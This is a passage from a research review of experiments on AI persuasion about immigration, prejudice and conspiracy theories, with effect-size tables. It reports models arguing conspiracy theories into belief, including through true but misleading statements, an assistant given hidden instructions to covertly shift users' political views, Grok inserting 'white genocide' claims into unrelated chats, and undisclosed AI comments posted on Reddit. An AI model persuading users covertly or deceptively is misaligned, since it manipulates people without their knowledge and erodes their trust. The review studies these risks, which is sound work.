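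In the first experiment, in August 2025, the AI argued only in favour of the benefit. Participants talked with one of four models, watched a 43-second video in which a human advocate made the case, or watched an unrelated video. The share of people in favour rose by 20.3 percentage points after a conversation and by 13.5 after the advocate's video. On the full five-point scale, support rose by 0.57 points and 0.42 points respectively, a smaller relative gap.

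The AI outperformed the advertisement partly because it had more time. A conversation could last up to 500 seconds, and the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words. A campaign that could hold a voter's attention for eight minutes would presumably show more than a single 43-second video. The experiment also can't show whether AI is better than human campaigners at arguing for exclusion, because no participant saw an advertisement against the benefit.

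In the second experiment, in November 2025, participants first had to say whether they agreed or disagreed with the policy, and the chatbot then argued the opposite side. The table shows the effects on the yes-or-no version of the tuition question, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

| Model | AI argues against the benefit, to supporters | AI argues for the benefit, to opponents |
|---|---|---|
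| GPT-5 | 9.1 (4.6 to 13.6) | 22.5 (18.0 to 27.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.1 (2.5 to 11.7) | 31.4 (26.9 to 35.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 5.2 (0.5 to 9.8) | 25.2 (20.8 to 29.6) |
| Grok 4 | 4.9 (0.3 to 9.5) | 19.1 (14.8 to 23.5) |

All four models moved supporters toward opposing the benefit, by about 7 points on average, and opponents toward supporting it, by about 25. On the five-point scale, the effects were 0.17 to 0.37 in the exclusionary direction and 0.57 to 0.96 in the inclusive one. So AI arguments against a benefit for immigrants do persuade people who disagree with them, but arguments for the benefit were three or four times as effective on its opponents.

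These results don't show that exclusionary arguments are inherently weaker. Chen, Kalla and Le randomly assigned the models but not the direction of the argument, which depended on what each participant already thought, so the two columns describe different people. If supporters of the benefit hold their view more firmly than opponents do, equally good arguments would produce unequal effects. There is some reason to think they do, since Argyle and colleagues cite research finding that liberals hold their views on immigration with more moral conviction than conservatives do and change them less readily.

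Chen, Kalla and Le list other possible explanations for the asymmetry. The models may be better at arguing for positions that Democrats favour. Conservatives who sign up for paid surveys on Prolific, the site that supplied the participants, may be unusually open to persuasion. Or the asymmetry could be specific to the issues the researchers chose.

The minimum wage results count against a general rule that the models argue badly for conservative positions. On the yes-or-no question, the models did somewhat better when they argued for a higher minimum wage than when they argued against it. On the five-point scale, however, the conservative argument had the larger effect (0.56 to 0.70, compared with 0.32 to 0.52). The two measures can differ because many participants strongly supported the increase, and a strong supporter can become much less supportive without switching to opposition. Claude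 had the most lopsided results on tuition, but it was also the most persuasive model against the increase.

Open refusals to argue the exclusionary side don't explain much either. In the whole second experiment, the researchers found only one conversation in which a model (Claude) declined to persuade and set out both sides instead. They did not measure whether the models argued less forcefully for one side than for the other.

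Another possible explanation is that the case against the benefit is more familiar. This is speculative but fits the findings on information. Supporters have probably heard the claims that it rewards people who broke the law and that taxpayers will pay for it. Opponents may not know that states often require years of residence and attendance at a local high school, which the chatbots repeatedly mentioned when arguing in favour. To separate these explanations, researchers could divide the two arguments randomly among people with no settled view. The second experiment had no such group, because its opening question didn't allow a neutral answer.

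Chen, Kalla and Le also found that telling a model to lead with facts does not reliably make it more persuasive, which complicates the idea that facts are what make AI persuasive. They randomly assigned the information-heavy instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues. Across both topics, these instructions raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0.

An AI rating of 4,790 conversations supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence because chatbots adapt to the person they are talking to. Citing sources and numbers was unrelated to how much participants changed their views. Urging participants to act, for instance by calling a representative, had the strongest positive relation to attitude change, and rebutting them had the strongest negative one. But a call to action may often be a sign that persuasion has already happened, just as rebuttals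 are a sign that the participant is resisting. In one conversation, the chatbot called the tuition benefit unfair to citizens, declared that it and the participant agreed, and only then urged the participant to contact representatives and demand audits.

### Why an essay should be expected to do less

The student and the columnist want a text rather than a conversation, so the tuition results may have to be scaled down for their cases. When the four models argued against the benefit, their average effect was 0.24 on a five-point scale, which equals 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If a text keeps two-thirds of that effect, as static messages did in the British experiments, it would move supporters of the benefit by about 4 points. If Argyle and colleagues are right that conversation adds nothing, it would move them by the full 6. Neither ratio of text to conversation comes from an experiment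 designed to measure exclusionary arguments separately.

The loss is partly because a text can't respond to its reader. In one of the conversations about tuition, a participant objected to the cost, the strain on college places and the immediate problems the policy would cause, and the chatbot addressed each objection in turn. A columnist has to guess which objections a reader will have. A longer essay can cover more of them and include as many facts as a conversation, and the op-eds that Coppock, Ekins and Kirby tested moved readers by roughly 8 points. Length is therefore less of a limit than whether people finish reading.

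People also choose which essays to read, and those who choose an op-ed against admitting refugees will often agree with it already, whereas the tuition chatbots in the second experiment always faced someone who disagreed. Some readers who already agree may become more certain, but this wouldn't increase the number of people who hold the view. Bai and colleagues found that their AI messages worked slightly better on people who already leaned toward the policy. Someone who started at 80 out of 100 moved about 2 points more than someone who started at 40. This result was exploratory, and messages by human writers did not show the same pattern.

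Paying participants inflates the figures for both formats, but probably in different proportions. Conversations in the contest with human experts typically lasted 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would talk that long outside a survey. A short op-ed takes much less effort to read. The number of people who would never start talking to a chatbot could therefore outweigh its advantage per person, whereas an article reaches anyone who opens the newspaper.

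The AI's speed advantage over human writers also shrinks when they don't have to reply immediately. The AI outperformed champion debaters because it could produce in a second what took them minutes, but ordinary people with time to write matched GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Current models may well write better essays than most people, but the debating results don't show whether they do.

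## Experiments in which AI argues about minorities and conspiracy theories

Researchers who study prejudice nearly always try to reduce it. Few ethics boards would object to a chatbot that makes people more sympathetic to refugees, but one that made them more hostile would cause the harm under study. So although AI has argued for restrictive immigration policies in several experiments, hardly anyone has tested whether it can make people think worse of a group. To judge what the pamphlet calling a religious minority inferior might do, one has to reason from experiments that tried to reduce prejudice and from experiments on conspiracy theories, where researchers have been willing to mislead participants because they could correct the false claims before participants left.

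### A chatbot that argued for division

*Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) is a partial exception. In this experiment, GPT-4o talked with white Americans about immigrants from Latin America. In the divisive version, the chatbot argued over five rounds that the two groups' values and social norms clash. Another version stressed what everyone living in the United States shares, and a third argued that people can be both Latin American and American. The control group talked about technology. The table gives each version's effect relative to the control group in standard deviations, with an asterisk where chance is an unlikely explanation.

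| Outcome | Divisive | Shared identity | Dual identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the immigrants as a separate group | −0.04 | −0.32* | −0.29* |
| Believes diversity benefits society | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Willing to give money or goods | −0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Willing to act on immigrants' behalf | 0.04 | 0.24* | 0.05 |
| Signs up for emails from groups that help immigrants | −0.13 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

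The divisive conversations had no reliable effect, while both inclusive versions made participants less inclined to see immigrants as a separate group. Jeboda and colleagues suggest that a single conversation can weaken the boundary between groups more easily than it can create one, and that people may resist arguments that portray outsiders as adversaries.

The experiment supports this hopeful reading only weakly. The divisive group had 178 people and the control group 197, too few to detect an effect of 0.1 SD reliably. Even the difference between the two directions is uncertain. On the sense of separateness, the shared-identity version moved people about 0.55 scale points further in its intended direction than the divisive version did, but the published averages imply a standard error of roughly 0.29, so the difference is only borderline statistically significant.

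The researchers also excluded participants who misidentified what the chatbot had mostly talked about. That removed about 35% of the shared-identity group and 25% of the dual-identity group, but only 8% of the divisive group and 2% of the control group. Dropping people who missed an inclusive message probably makes the message look more effective than it was. The divisive message was also diluted, because shared American identity was about as prominent in the divisive conversations as in the ones meant to promote it.

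Two other experiments pushed people toward prejudice, though neither tested an AI's arguments. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) cites a 2019 British experiment in which exposing 57 people to the false story that Jews stayed away from work on 9/11 increased their prejudice against Jews. With so few people, the size of that effect is very uncertain.

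In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose traits for men and women with suggestions from an AI. Suggestions that reinforced gender stereotypes made the choices more stereotyped, and suggestions that challenged the stereotypes reversed the bias. But participants may have followed the suggestions without changing their opinions of men or women.

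### Stories and facts in the inclusive direction

Much more is known about how AI reduces prejudice. In Costello, Pennycook and colleagues' *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, 1,108 American adults talked with an AI about either immigration or smartphones. The AI imitated the deep canvassing that Kalla and Broockman's canvassers did on doorsteps. Prejudice against undocumented immigrants fell by 0.12 SD, and support for policies that favour them rose by 0.14 SD. Five weeks later, during the 2024 presidential election, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 0 to 100 scale.

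These effects are small, but they lasted through a campaign full of talk about immigration. The conversations that changed people most tended to be ones in which the AI asked about the participant's experience with immigration, the participant admitted to having none, and the AI told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges that only supplied information did not predict any change. As with the tuition chatbots, the AI adapted to each person, so we can't tell from the transcripts whether the stories caused the change.

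A randomised comparison of techniques supports the same conclusion, at least in Britain. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026) first tested 554 people in the UK. In a role-play, the AI asked some of them to imagine leaving home or arriving at a border and to describe their thoughts and feelings. Others had their misconceptions about refugees corrected with facts, talked about refugees' emotional hardships, or examined their own views in an interview. The control group discussed cats and dogs.

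Role-play raised willingness to support refugees by 9.7 points on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with 3.6 for the conversation about hardship and 2.9 for the interview. Factual correction raised it by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. Role-play also raised support for refugee-friendly policies by 5.7 points. The role-play lasted twelve rounds and the other techniques lasted six, so its advantage might come partly from length, though the researchers report that the main findings largely held after adjusting for duration.

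Factual correction did better in Kenya, which hosts one of the world's largest refugee populations. Among 250 Kenyans, role-play raised support by 12.6 points and factual correction by 6.9. On policy, their effects were about equal, at 6.0 and 6.4 points. Facts can therefore change views about refugees, despite the British result.

None of the techniques reliably changed participants' general perceptions of refugees, such as how warm or trustworthy they seem. In the first British study, role-play and the conversation about hardship each improved perceptions by about 4 points, with a margin of error of nearly 5, so a small improvement is possible. But in the third experiment, also British, perceptions two weeks after the conversations were no better in any group than in the control group. People seem able to become more willing to help refugees without thinking better of them. If the reverse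 also holds, the columnist's op-ed could reduce support for admitting refugees without making readers dislike them, while the pamphlet would be aimed at the kind of attitude that changes least.

It is less clear how long the gains last. In the third experiment, support among people who had done the role-play was 5.9 points higher than in the control group after two weeks, and their support for refugee-friendly policies was 9.6 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant once Bashardoust and colleagues adjusted for the number of comparisons.

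In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for transgender rights by appealing to each participant's moral values. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 SD, depending on the question, but much of the gain had disappeared a week later. About 12% of the people assigned to a conversation dropped out before the end, compared with 1.5% of the control group, who had no conversation. If those who quit were the ones who disliked the message, the initial figures are too high, although the researchers' adjustments for dropout gave similar results.

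### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Facts worked well against prejudice that included a factual claim. In a study on the website of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, Rabb and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories, including claims that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events and that the Holocaust has been exaggerated. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against each participant's own version of the theory. Belief was about 82 on a 0 to 100 scale before the conversation, and it fell by 13.1 points more than among people who had talked with the AI about working from home.

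Another group read only that their belief was a dangerous antisemitic conspiracy theory. The AI's arguments lowered belief by 9.3 points more than that label did. The label made the researchers' opinion plain, so it is less likely that participants were just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The effect was about as large as in earlier experiments on ordinary conspiracy theories, so counterargument seems to work on these beliefs despite the centuries of prejudice behind them.

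Feelings toward Jews changed less. Across the whole sample, favourability rose by about 1 point out of 100, which could be due to chance. Among the 266 participants who began with an unfavourable view, it rose by 7.3 points. Rabb and colleagues estimate that roughly half of this improvement remained after five weeks, based on how well each person's immediate change predicted their later one. A direct comparison of the groups at five weeks still showed an effect on belief but no significant effect on favourability.

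The result among hostile participants suggests that false beliefs help to sustain prejudice. If removing such a belief makes some people less hostile, planting one might make others more hostile. For ethical reasons, the closest experiments on using AI to plant beliefs used conspiracy theories that people were unsure about and ended with a correction.

### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

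*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. People named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. An AI then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random. Topics included the Kennedy assassination, the moon landing and 9/11. An AI fact-checker rated 91% of the participants' theories false.

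In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two changes could easily be due to chance. The table shows how belief changed with other models and instructions.

| Model | AI argues for the theory | AI argues against the theory |
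|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

(A seventh version, GPT-5.2, mostly declined to promote the theories.)

Although the average shifts were equal, large shifts were more common when the AI argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more in that condition, compared with 7% when the AI argued in favour. Arguing for the theory more often persuaded people that there might be some truth in it, while arguing against it was better at getting them to abandon it. Yet participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory, and said it told them more that they hadn't heard before.

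Corrections worked very well. After the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory in the first experiment, participants read that it might have used false or fabricated information, and a second chatbot then rebutted its specific false claims. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. A planted belief can be removed, then, at least within minutes and by an AI that can see the whole earlier conversation. Someone who finds the pamphlet in the letterbox gets no such correction. Costello and colleagues did not test how long the planted beliefs would have lasted uncorrected, because leaving them in place would have been unethical.

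### What the truth constraint changed

In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the effect of arguing for them fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Arguing against the theories remained about as effective as before. Requiring accuracy seems to have helped much more here than the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues would suggest, since made-up information did not make AI more persuasive in those experiments. The topics probably explain the difference, because there are plenty of true statements to use in arguing for or against a tax, but not in arguing that the moon landing was faked.

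The constraint reduced the average effect by roughly 7 points, about 4 because the AI's arguments were weaker and about 3 because it sometimes failed to argue its assigned side. In about 15% of the conversations, the AI did not really argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, the AI still promoted the theory, and belief rose by between 7 and 8 points, about 64% of the previous effect.

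The remaining effect came largely from true statements that give a false impression. For example, an AI can mention a real inconsistency in an official report and leave out the ordinary explanation. Belief rose by about 5 points even in the quarter of constrained conversations with the most accurate claims.

This limits what a truth constraint could do about exclusionary arguments. It should help most against a claim such as "this minority secretly runs the banks", which has little accurate evidence behind it. It would weaken the student's brief for lower immigration much less. Someone could also write a pamphlet that reports real crimes accurately but leaves out how rare they are. The AI canvassing experiment hints that stories do more than statistics to change feelings about a group. If so, one true and upsetting story may be enough to make the pamphlet persuasive.

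### What people would post

Private belief and public expression diverged in the fourth experiment. Its 1,272 participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people likely to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share likely to post against it rose by 22.2.

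Arguing for a theory had far weaker effects. The share likely to post in favour of the theory rose by a little under 9 percentage points after conversations with Claude or Grok, but neither increase was quite statistically significant. Gemini produced no reliable change. Arguing against a theory affected posting about three times as much as arguing for it, excluding conversations in which the AI didn't argue its assigned side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading a falsehood could damage their reputation.

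That protection depends on what a person's audience will tolerate. Someone newly persuaded of a theory about Jews might keep quiet about it among colleagues but still post it in a group where everyone agrees. The mock posts had no particular audience, so they can't show whether people would be as cautious with some audiences as with others.

### The argument from symmetry

AI can reduce prejudice and can argue both for and against conspiracy theories, so perhaps it can also increase prejudice by about as much as it reduces it. If so, a chatbot like the canvassing one that argued for exclusion instead would raise prejudice by about 0.12 SD. A role-play that cast people as the victim of an attack by a refugee might lower support for refugees by up to 10 points.

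The conspiracy experiments support this inference better than the tuition experiments could, because Costello and colleagues randomly assigned the two sides to people who had all started near the middle. The two sides had about equal effects. If people were naturally better at resisting bad arguments than good ones, the bad arguments should have had a smaller effect.

But people near the middle are the easiest to persuade, and many readers of the pamphlet will already have a settled opinion of the minority, perhaps because they have neighbours who belong to it. Settled opinions can change. Belief fell by 13 points among the believers in antisemitic theories, and Velez and Liu weakened people's agreement with political positions they cared deeply about. But the first experiment moved people away from a false belief and the second concerned political issues, so we can't tell from either whether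 an AI could talk someone with friendly feelings toward a minority into contempt for it.

Conspiracy theories also differ from much prejudice in that they make factual claims. Evidence can change how likely it seems that a government hid something, but whether a group of people deserves respect doesn't depend on evidence in the same way. The refugee experiments changed support for helping refugees without reliably changing how people saw refugees, and the ADL study found a large drop in false belief but almost no average change in favourability.

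The near-zero average improvement in the ADL study doesn't imply that an AI promoting the same theories would have a near-zero effect. Most participants already viewed Jews at least somewhat favourably, which left limited room for improvement, and the improvement appeared among the hostile minority, whose views had plenty of room to improve. An AI that promoted the theories to the friendly majority would have ample room to make their opinions worse.

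Novelty may also have helped the chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories, since participants said they had learned more from them. Most people have already heard hostile claims about immigrants from news and campaigns, so an AI repeating those claims might add less. But an obscure claim about a small religious group could be new to nearly everyone.

However, the design of the chatbots may have made hostile conversations look less persuasive than they could be. Bashardoust and colleagues refined their inclusive conversations through pilot runs and feedback from people who had volunteered with refugees. No published experiment has refined a hostile conversation as carefully, but a committed propagandist could. The divisive chatbot's weak result is therefore poor evidence of what a practised campaign could achieve.

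For factual claims about a group, it is reasonable to assume for now that AI arguments for and against a claim are about equally persuasive. An AI arguing for a false story about a minority might move an unsure listener by 10 points or more, and by less if it had to be accurate. An AI arguing that a minority is inferior might have an effect of about 0.1 SD, but that is only a guess based on experiments that pushed toward inclusion. In the nearest direct test, Jeboda and colleagues measured how much people valued diversity after a divisive conversation, and the results are consistent with either an effect of that size or no effect.

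## Field experiments on canvassing, campaigns and everyday chatbot use

Like a survey experiment, a field experiment assigns messages at random, but it delivers them where people would ordinarily meet them, such as in the letterbox, on the doorstep or while asking a chatbot about a holiday. People can throw the leaflet away, shut the door or change the subject. The average effect includes those who do, so it is smaller than a survey result and closer to what the columnist's op-ed or the campaign group's chatbot would achieve.

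### Election campaigns

American campaigns have paid for much of this research to find out whether their leaflets work. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 existing studies and added nine new ones. In the existing studies, letters, calls, visits and advertisements during the last two months of a general election changed about one vote in 800. The highest figure compatible with the data was one in 175. With the new studies included, the estimated effect of personal contact on vote choice was 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from −0.5 to 1.7.

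Some obvious explanations for this don't hold up. Rival campaigns can't have cancelled out the effect, because they didn't know which voters the researchers had assigned to be contacted. Incompetent canvassers are an unlikely cause, since the organisation behind the nine new studies had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 mayoral primary. Voters weren't tired of canvassers either, because most in these contests had received no other persuasive visit at home.

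Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that voters in a general election can rely on the candidates' party labels, and by the last weeks they have already heard everything they care to remember. Campaign contact did shift votes on ballot measures, where no party label appears, by an average of 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.0). Calls and visits about a measure on affirmative action shifted votes by about 4 points.

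Contact can also work in general elections if it comes early, but the effect fades. Two of the studies show this pattern. Their effects are given in percentage points, and the Ohio figures are approximate conversions from SD units.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured near the election | Contact near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailers, state legislature | +3.0 | −0.7 | +1.6, not significant |
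| Door-to-door canvassing, Ohio Senate race | +6 | 0 | −1, not significant |

Changing attitudes toward refugees in an ordinary year is more like persuading voters on a ballot measure or early in a campaign than in the last weeks of a presidential race. The review's estimate of zero effect is therefore probably too low for the columnist's op-ed. A shift of a few points that fades within weeks would fit the evidence better, at least among the op-ed's readers. For the same reason, persuasion is more likely to work in a referendum on immigration than in a general election where immigration is one of many issues.

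Campaign advertisements have small effects even on people who have to watch them. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran a survey experiment nearly every week of the 2016 presidential campaign. The experiments included 34,000 Americans, who watched either one or two of 49 real campaign advertisements or, as a control, one for car insurance. A campaign advertisement shifted opinions of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or about 1 point out of 100. The effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points and could have been due to chance. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and Democrats responded much like Republicans. The largest effect in any single week was 0.43 scale points, according to the article's *Errata*.

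The subject matter probably explains the small effects. Inattention can't, since these participants had to watch. Nearly everyone had a firm opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, but few people have one about college tuition for undocumented immigrants. So the apparent gap between AI experiments and campaign experiments comes partly from comparing obscure policies with famous people, and only partly from comparing surveys with ordinary life. Immigration as a whole lies somewhere in between, since most people have a view on it but not on every policy it involves.

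Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) showed advertisements more than 1.1 million times in a field experiment and compared the Democratic vote share across precincts. The effect was again small, and the estimate was fairly precise.

Small effects can still matter when a message reaches enough people. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) cite research suggesting that heavy advertising can meaningfully affect a close race. They also found that it is hard to predict which advertisements will persuade. Campaigns can find out by running experiments, but this mainly benefits those that can afford to show the winning advertisement widely. An AI that drafts fifty versions of an exclusionary advertisement would save a campaign some writing, but the campaign would still have to pay for testing and airtime.

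### Arguments on the doorstep, with and without stories

Kalla and Broockman ran three canvassing experiments that directly addressed exclusionary attitudes, in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. The first experiment took place in Tennessee and California in autumn 2018, while President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants approaching the border.

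In the full version of the conversation, canvassers asked what the voter thought about immigration policy and listened without criticising the answer. They told a story about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants. Then they asked the voter to describe a time someone had shown them compassion when they really needed it. After that, they corrected common misconceptions and argued for inclusive policies. A shorter version left out the stories but kept the corrections and arguments, much like an ordinary political canvass.

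The full conversation reduced exclusionary attitudes by 0.08 SD, averaged over three follow-up surveys. The effect on policy views was 0.11 SD after a week and 0.08 SD in the last survey, which took place on average about four and a half months after the visit. Prejudice fell by 0.07 SD at first and by 0.05 SD in the last survey, where the result was no longer quite significant. These averages include people who opened the door and then declined to talk. Among those who began the conversation, the overall effect was about 0.12 SD, close to what Costello and colleagues later found for an AI that imitated the method.

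Without the stories, the effect was 0.02 SD, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two versions was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect of up to about 0.06 SD from arguments alone.

The full conversation also lasted longer, averaging 11 minutes compared with five for the shorter one. Kalla and Broockman say that lengthening the shorter version with extra arguments would have raised a new question about whether those arguments were any good. They also note that in their second experiment a longer conversation worked no better than a shorter one. But the shorter conversation there still lasted nearly eight minutes and included a story, so five minutes may be too little time to change someone's mind about immigration.

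Arguments had little effect on doorsteps, yet facts were the most effective ingredient in the British chatbot experiments. Timing may account for some of the difference. The canvassing surveys began four days after the visit, whereas the chatbot studies measured opinions within minutes, before the effect could fade. A canvasser can also make only a handful of claims in five minutes, while the chatbots made dozens. The British experiments also covered hundreds of policies, most of them less familiar than immigration was during that election.

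The second and third experiments concerned transgender people. In the second, some canvassers told no stories and asked for none, but showed voters a video on their phones in which a transgender woman described how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's toilet and other customers stepped in. This reduced exclusionary attitudes by 0.08 SD, the same as when canvassers and voters also exchanged stories. The effect was still present a month later, even after all respondents watched a hostile advertisement partway through the follow-up survey. The third experiment tested telephone calls, which had about half the effect (0.04 SD).

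*Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) reports three more field studies in which hearing about an outgroup member's experience was enough to reduce prejudice. The effect was no weaker when canvassers did not ask voters for a similar experience of their own.

This is mildly reassuring about the student's brief. A canvasser who lists reasons to admit fewer immigrants might well have as little effect as one who lists reasons to admit more. The risk from the pamphlet is harder to dismiss, because a hostile writer can also tell stories.

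However, Kalla and Broockman tested the method only toward inclusion, and it may not work as well in reverse. Their canvassers asked voters to recall receiving compassion, a value that favours helping people. A canvasser arguing for exclusion would have to appeal to something else, perhaps fear or a sense of unfairness. But the theory behind the method is that people lower their guard when they don't feel judged, which could apply to exclusionary views as well as inclusive ones. Someone who feels that polite society condemns their views on immigration might find an uncritical listener especially persuasive. Stories don't reliably persuade people in any direction, though. Kalla and Broockman mention an earlier canvassing experiment on abortion in which they failed to persuade voters.

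### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had an agenda

A chatbot that millions of people already use is a cheaper way to reach them than canvassing. The worry is that whoever controls it could turn its users against a group without telling them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this kind of covert persuasion in ordinary chatbot use, but the subject was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone.

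They built their own AI assistant, with web search, voice and an app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting used to the assistant, 3,160 people entered the experiment:

- For 1,422 of them, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against their view of basic income for the next eight weeks. It was to do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally, for instance in a conversation about jobs or taxes.
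- Another 1,106 used the same assistant without the instructions.
- The remaining 632 also used the normal assistant, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Only 44% of the people the assistant was supposed to persuade had at least one conversation in which it argued its assigned side. After five weeks, it had mentioned basic income to only a third of them. The researchers then gave all the groups an economic news story and suggested conversation topics about money, which brought the figure to 60% by the end, but some of the mentions were too hedged or balanced to count as persuasion.

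The table compares both kinds of persuasion with their control groups.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes toward the side argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift on a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |
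| Users' impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade them | +0.13 SD | +1.55 SD |
| Users' impression that it was biased | +0.12 SD | +1.28 SD |

The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 0.069 SD. It is statistically significant because the researchers had committed in advance to testing only for movement in the intended direction.

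The overt conversation moved supporters of basic income by 0.42 SD and opponents by 0.22 SD. In the tuition experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, opponents of the benefit moved much further than supporters. Together, these results make it less likely that AI is generally bad at arguing against generous policies, and more likely that the lopsided tuition results were specific to that issue.

### Where the tenfold gap comes from

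One overt conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion. Being assigned to the stealth group raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on them was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 SD. Lack of exposure therefore explains roughly a factor of two. The remaining factor of five is the difference between the effect of the overt conversation and the effect of stealth persuasion on people who received it.

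Part of that factor must be timing. The survey measured the overt effect immediately, while stealth participants might have last read about basic income weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the survey, the stealth effect was 0.10 SD, three times the average. These people weren't randomly selected, and the researchers thought of the comparison only afterwards, but the pattern is what fading would produce. The overt effect would have faded too. If 40% of it remained after a month, as in the British experiments, it would still have been about four times the stealth effect. Nobody knows whether that much remained, because Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned later survey when the first results were so small.

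Passing remarks, such as a sentence or two about basic income in the middle of budgeting advice, seem to have little effect however often they occur, which probably explains the rest of the factor. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

A chatbot with hidden instructions can evidently persuade people once they are discussing the subject of those instructions at length. In a side experiment before the main one, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, it had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the others it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later. By the final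 survey, about nine weeks after the researchers had removed the instructions, it was 0.03 SD and no longer significant.

Immigration was the subject of only 0.3% of conversations on the platform, compared with 1.8% for economic problems and 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work. Members of the stealth group had about 65 conversations each during the eight-week experiment. At that rate, at most one in five would have raised immigration even once. A chatbot could bring it up unprompted, as Grok did in May 2025 when it inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, but users noticed almost at once.

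Users also seem to dislike much subtler attempts at persuasion. Members of the stealth group trusted the assistant as much as the control group did and used it about as often, but they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 SD on each measure. A company that depends on its users' goodwill would therefore have some reason to avoid such attempts, though a government or an ideologically motivated owner might not care.

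The experiment could overstate or understate how much chatbots would persuade people in other settings. Basic income is an obscure issue on which opinions should be easy to change, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues, of which immigration is one. They also paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, which probably created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. But the chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained, and a determined company could train a model to be more persuasive or give it slanted sources. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. The sample was unusual too, as the researchers emailed almost 5 million voters to enrol 4,423, and about half of those in the experiment were Democrats, while 16% were Republicans.

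Basic income isn't an exclusionary issue either, and the experiment concerns how a chatbot's owner might influence its users, whereas the four requests come from users who want to persuade somebody else. Persuasion should still have less effect in ordinary life than under experimental conditions, but the difference should be smallest for people who seek out the subject themselves, such as someone who asks a chatbot whether immigrants cause crime.

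### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

One field experiment tested AI-written arguments on people who had invited counterarguments. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which had 3.8 million members, people post an opinion, ask others to change it, and can award a "delta" to a comment that succeeds. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, reports that a University of Zurich team secretly posted AI-written replies there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the number of replies at more than 1,700. The team's draft paper claimed that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did.

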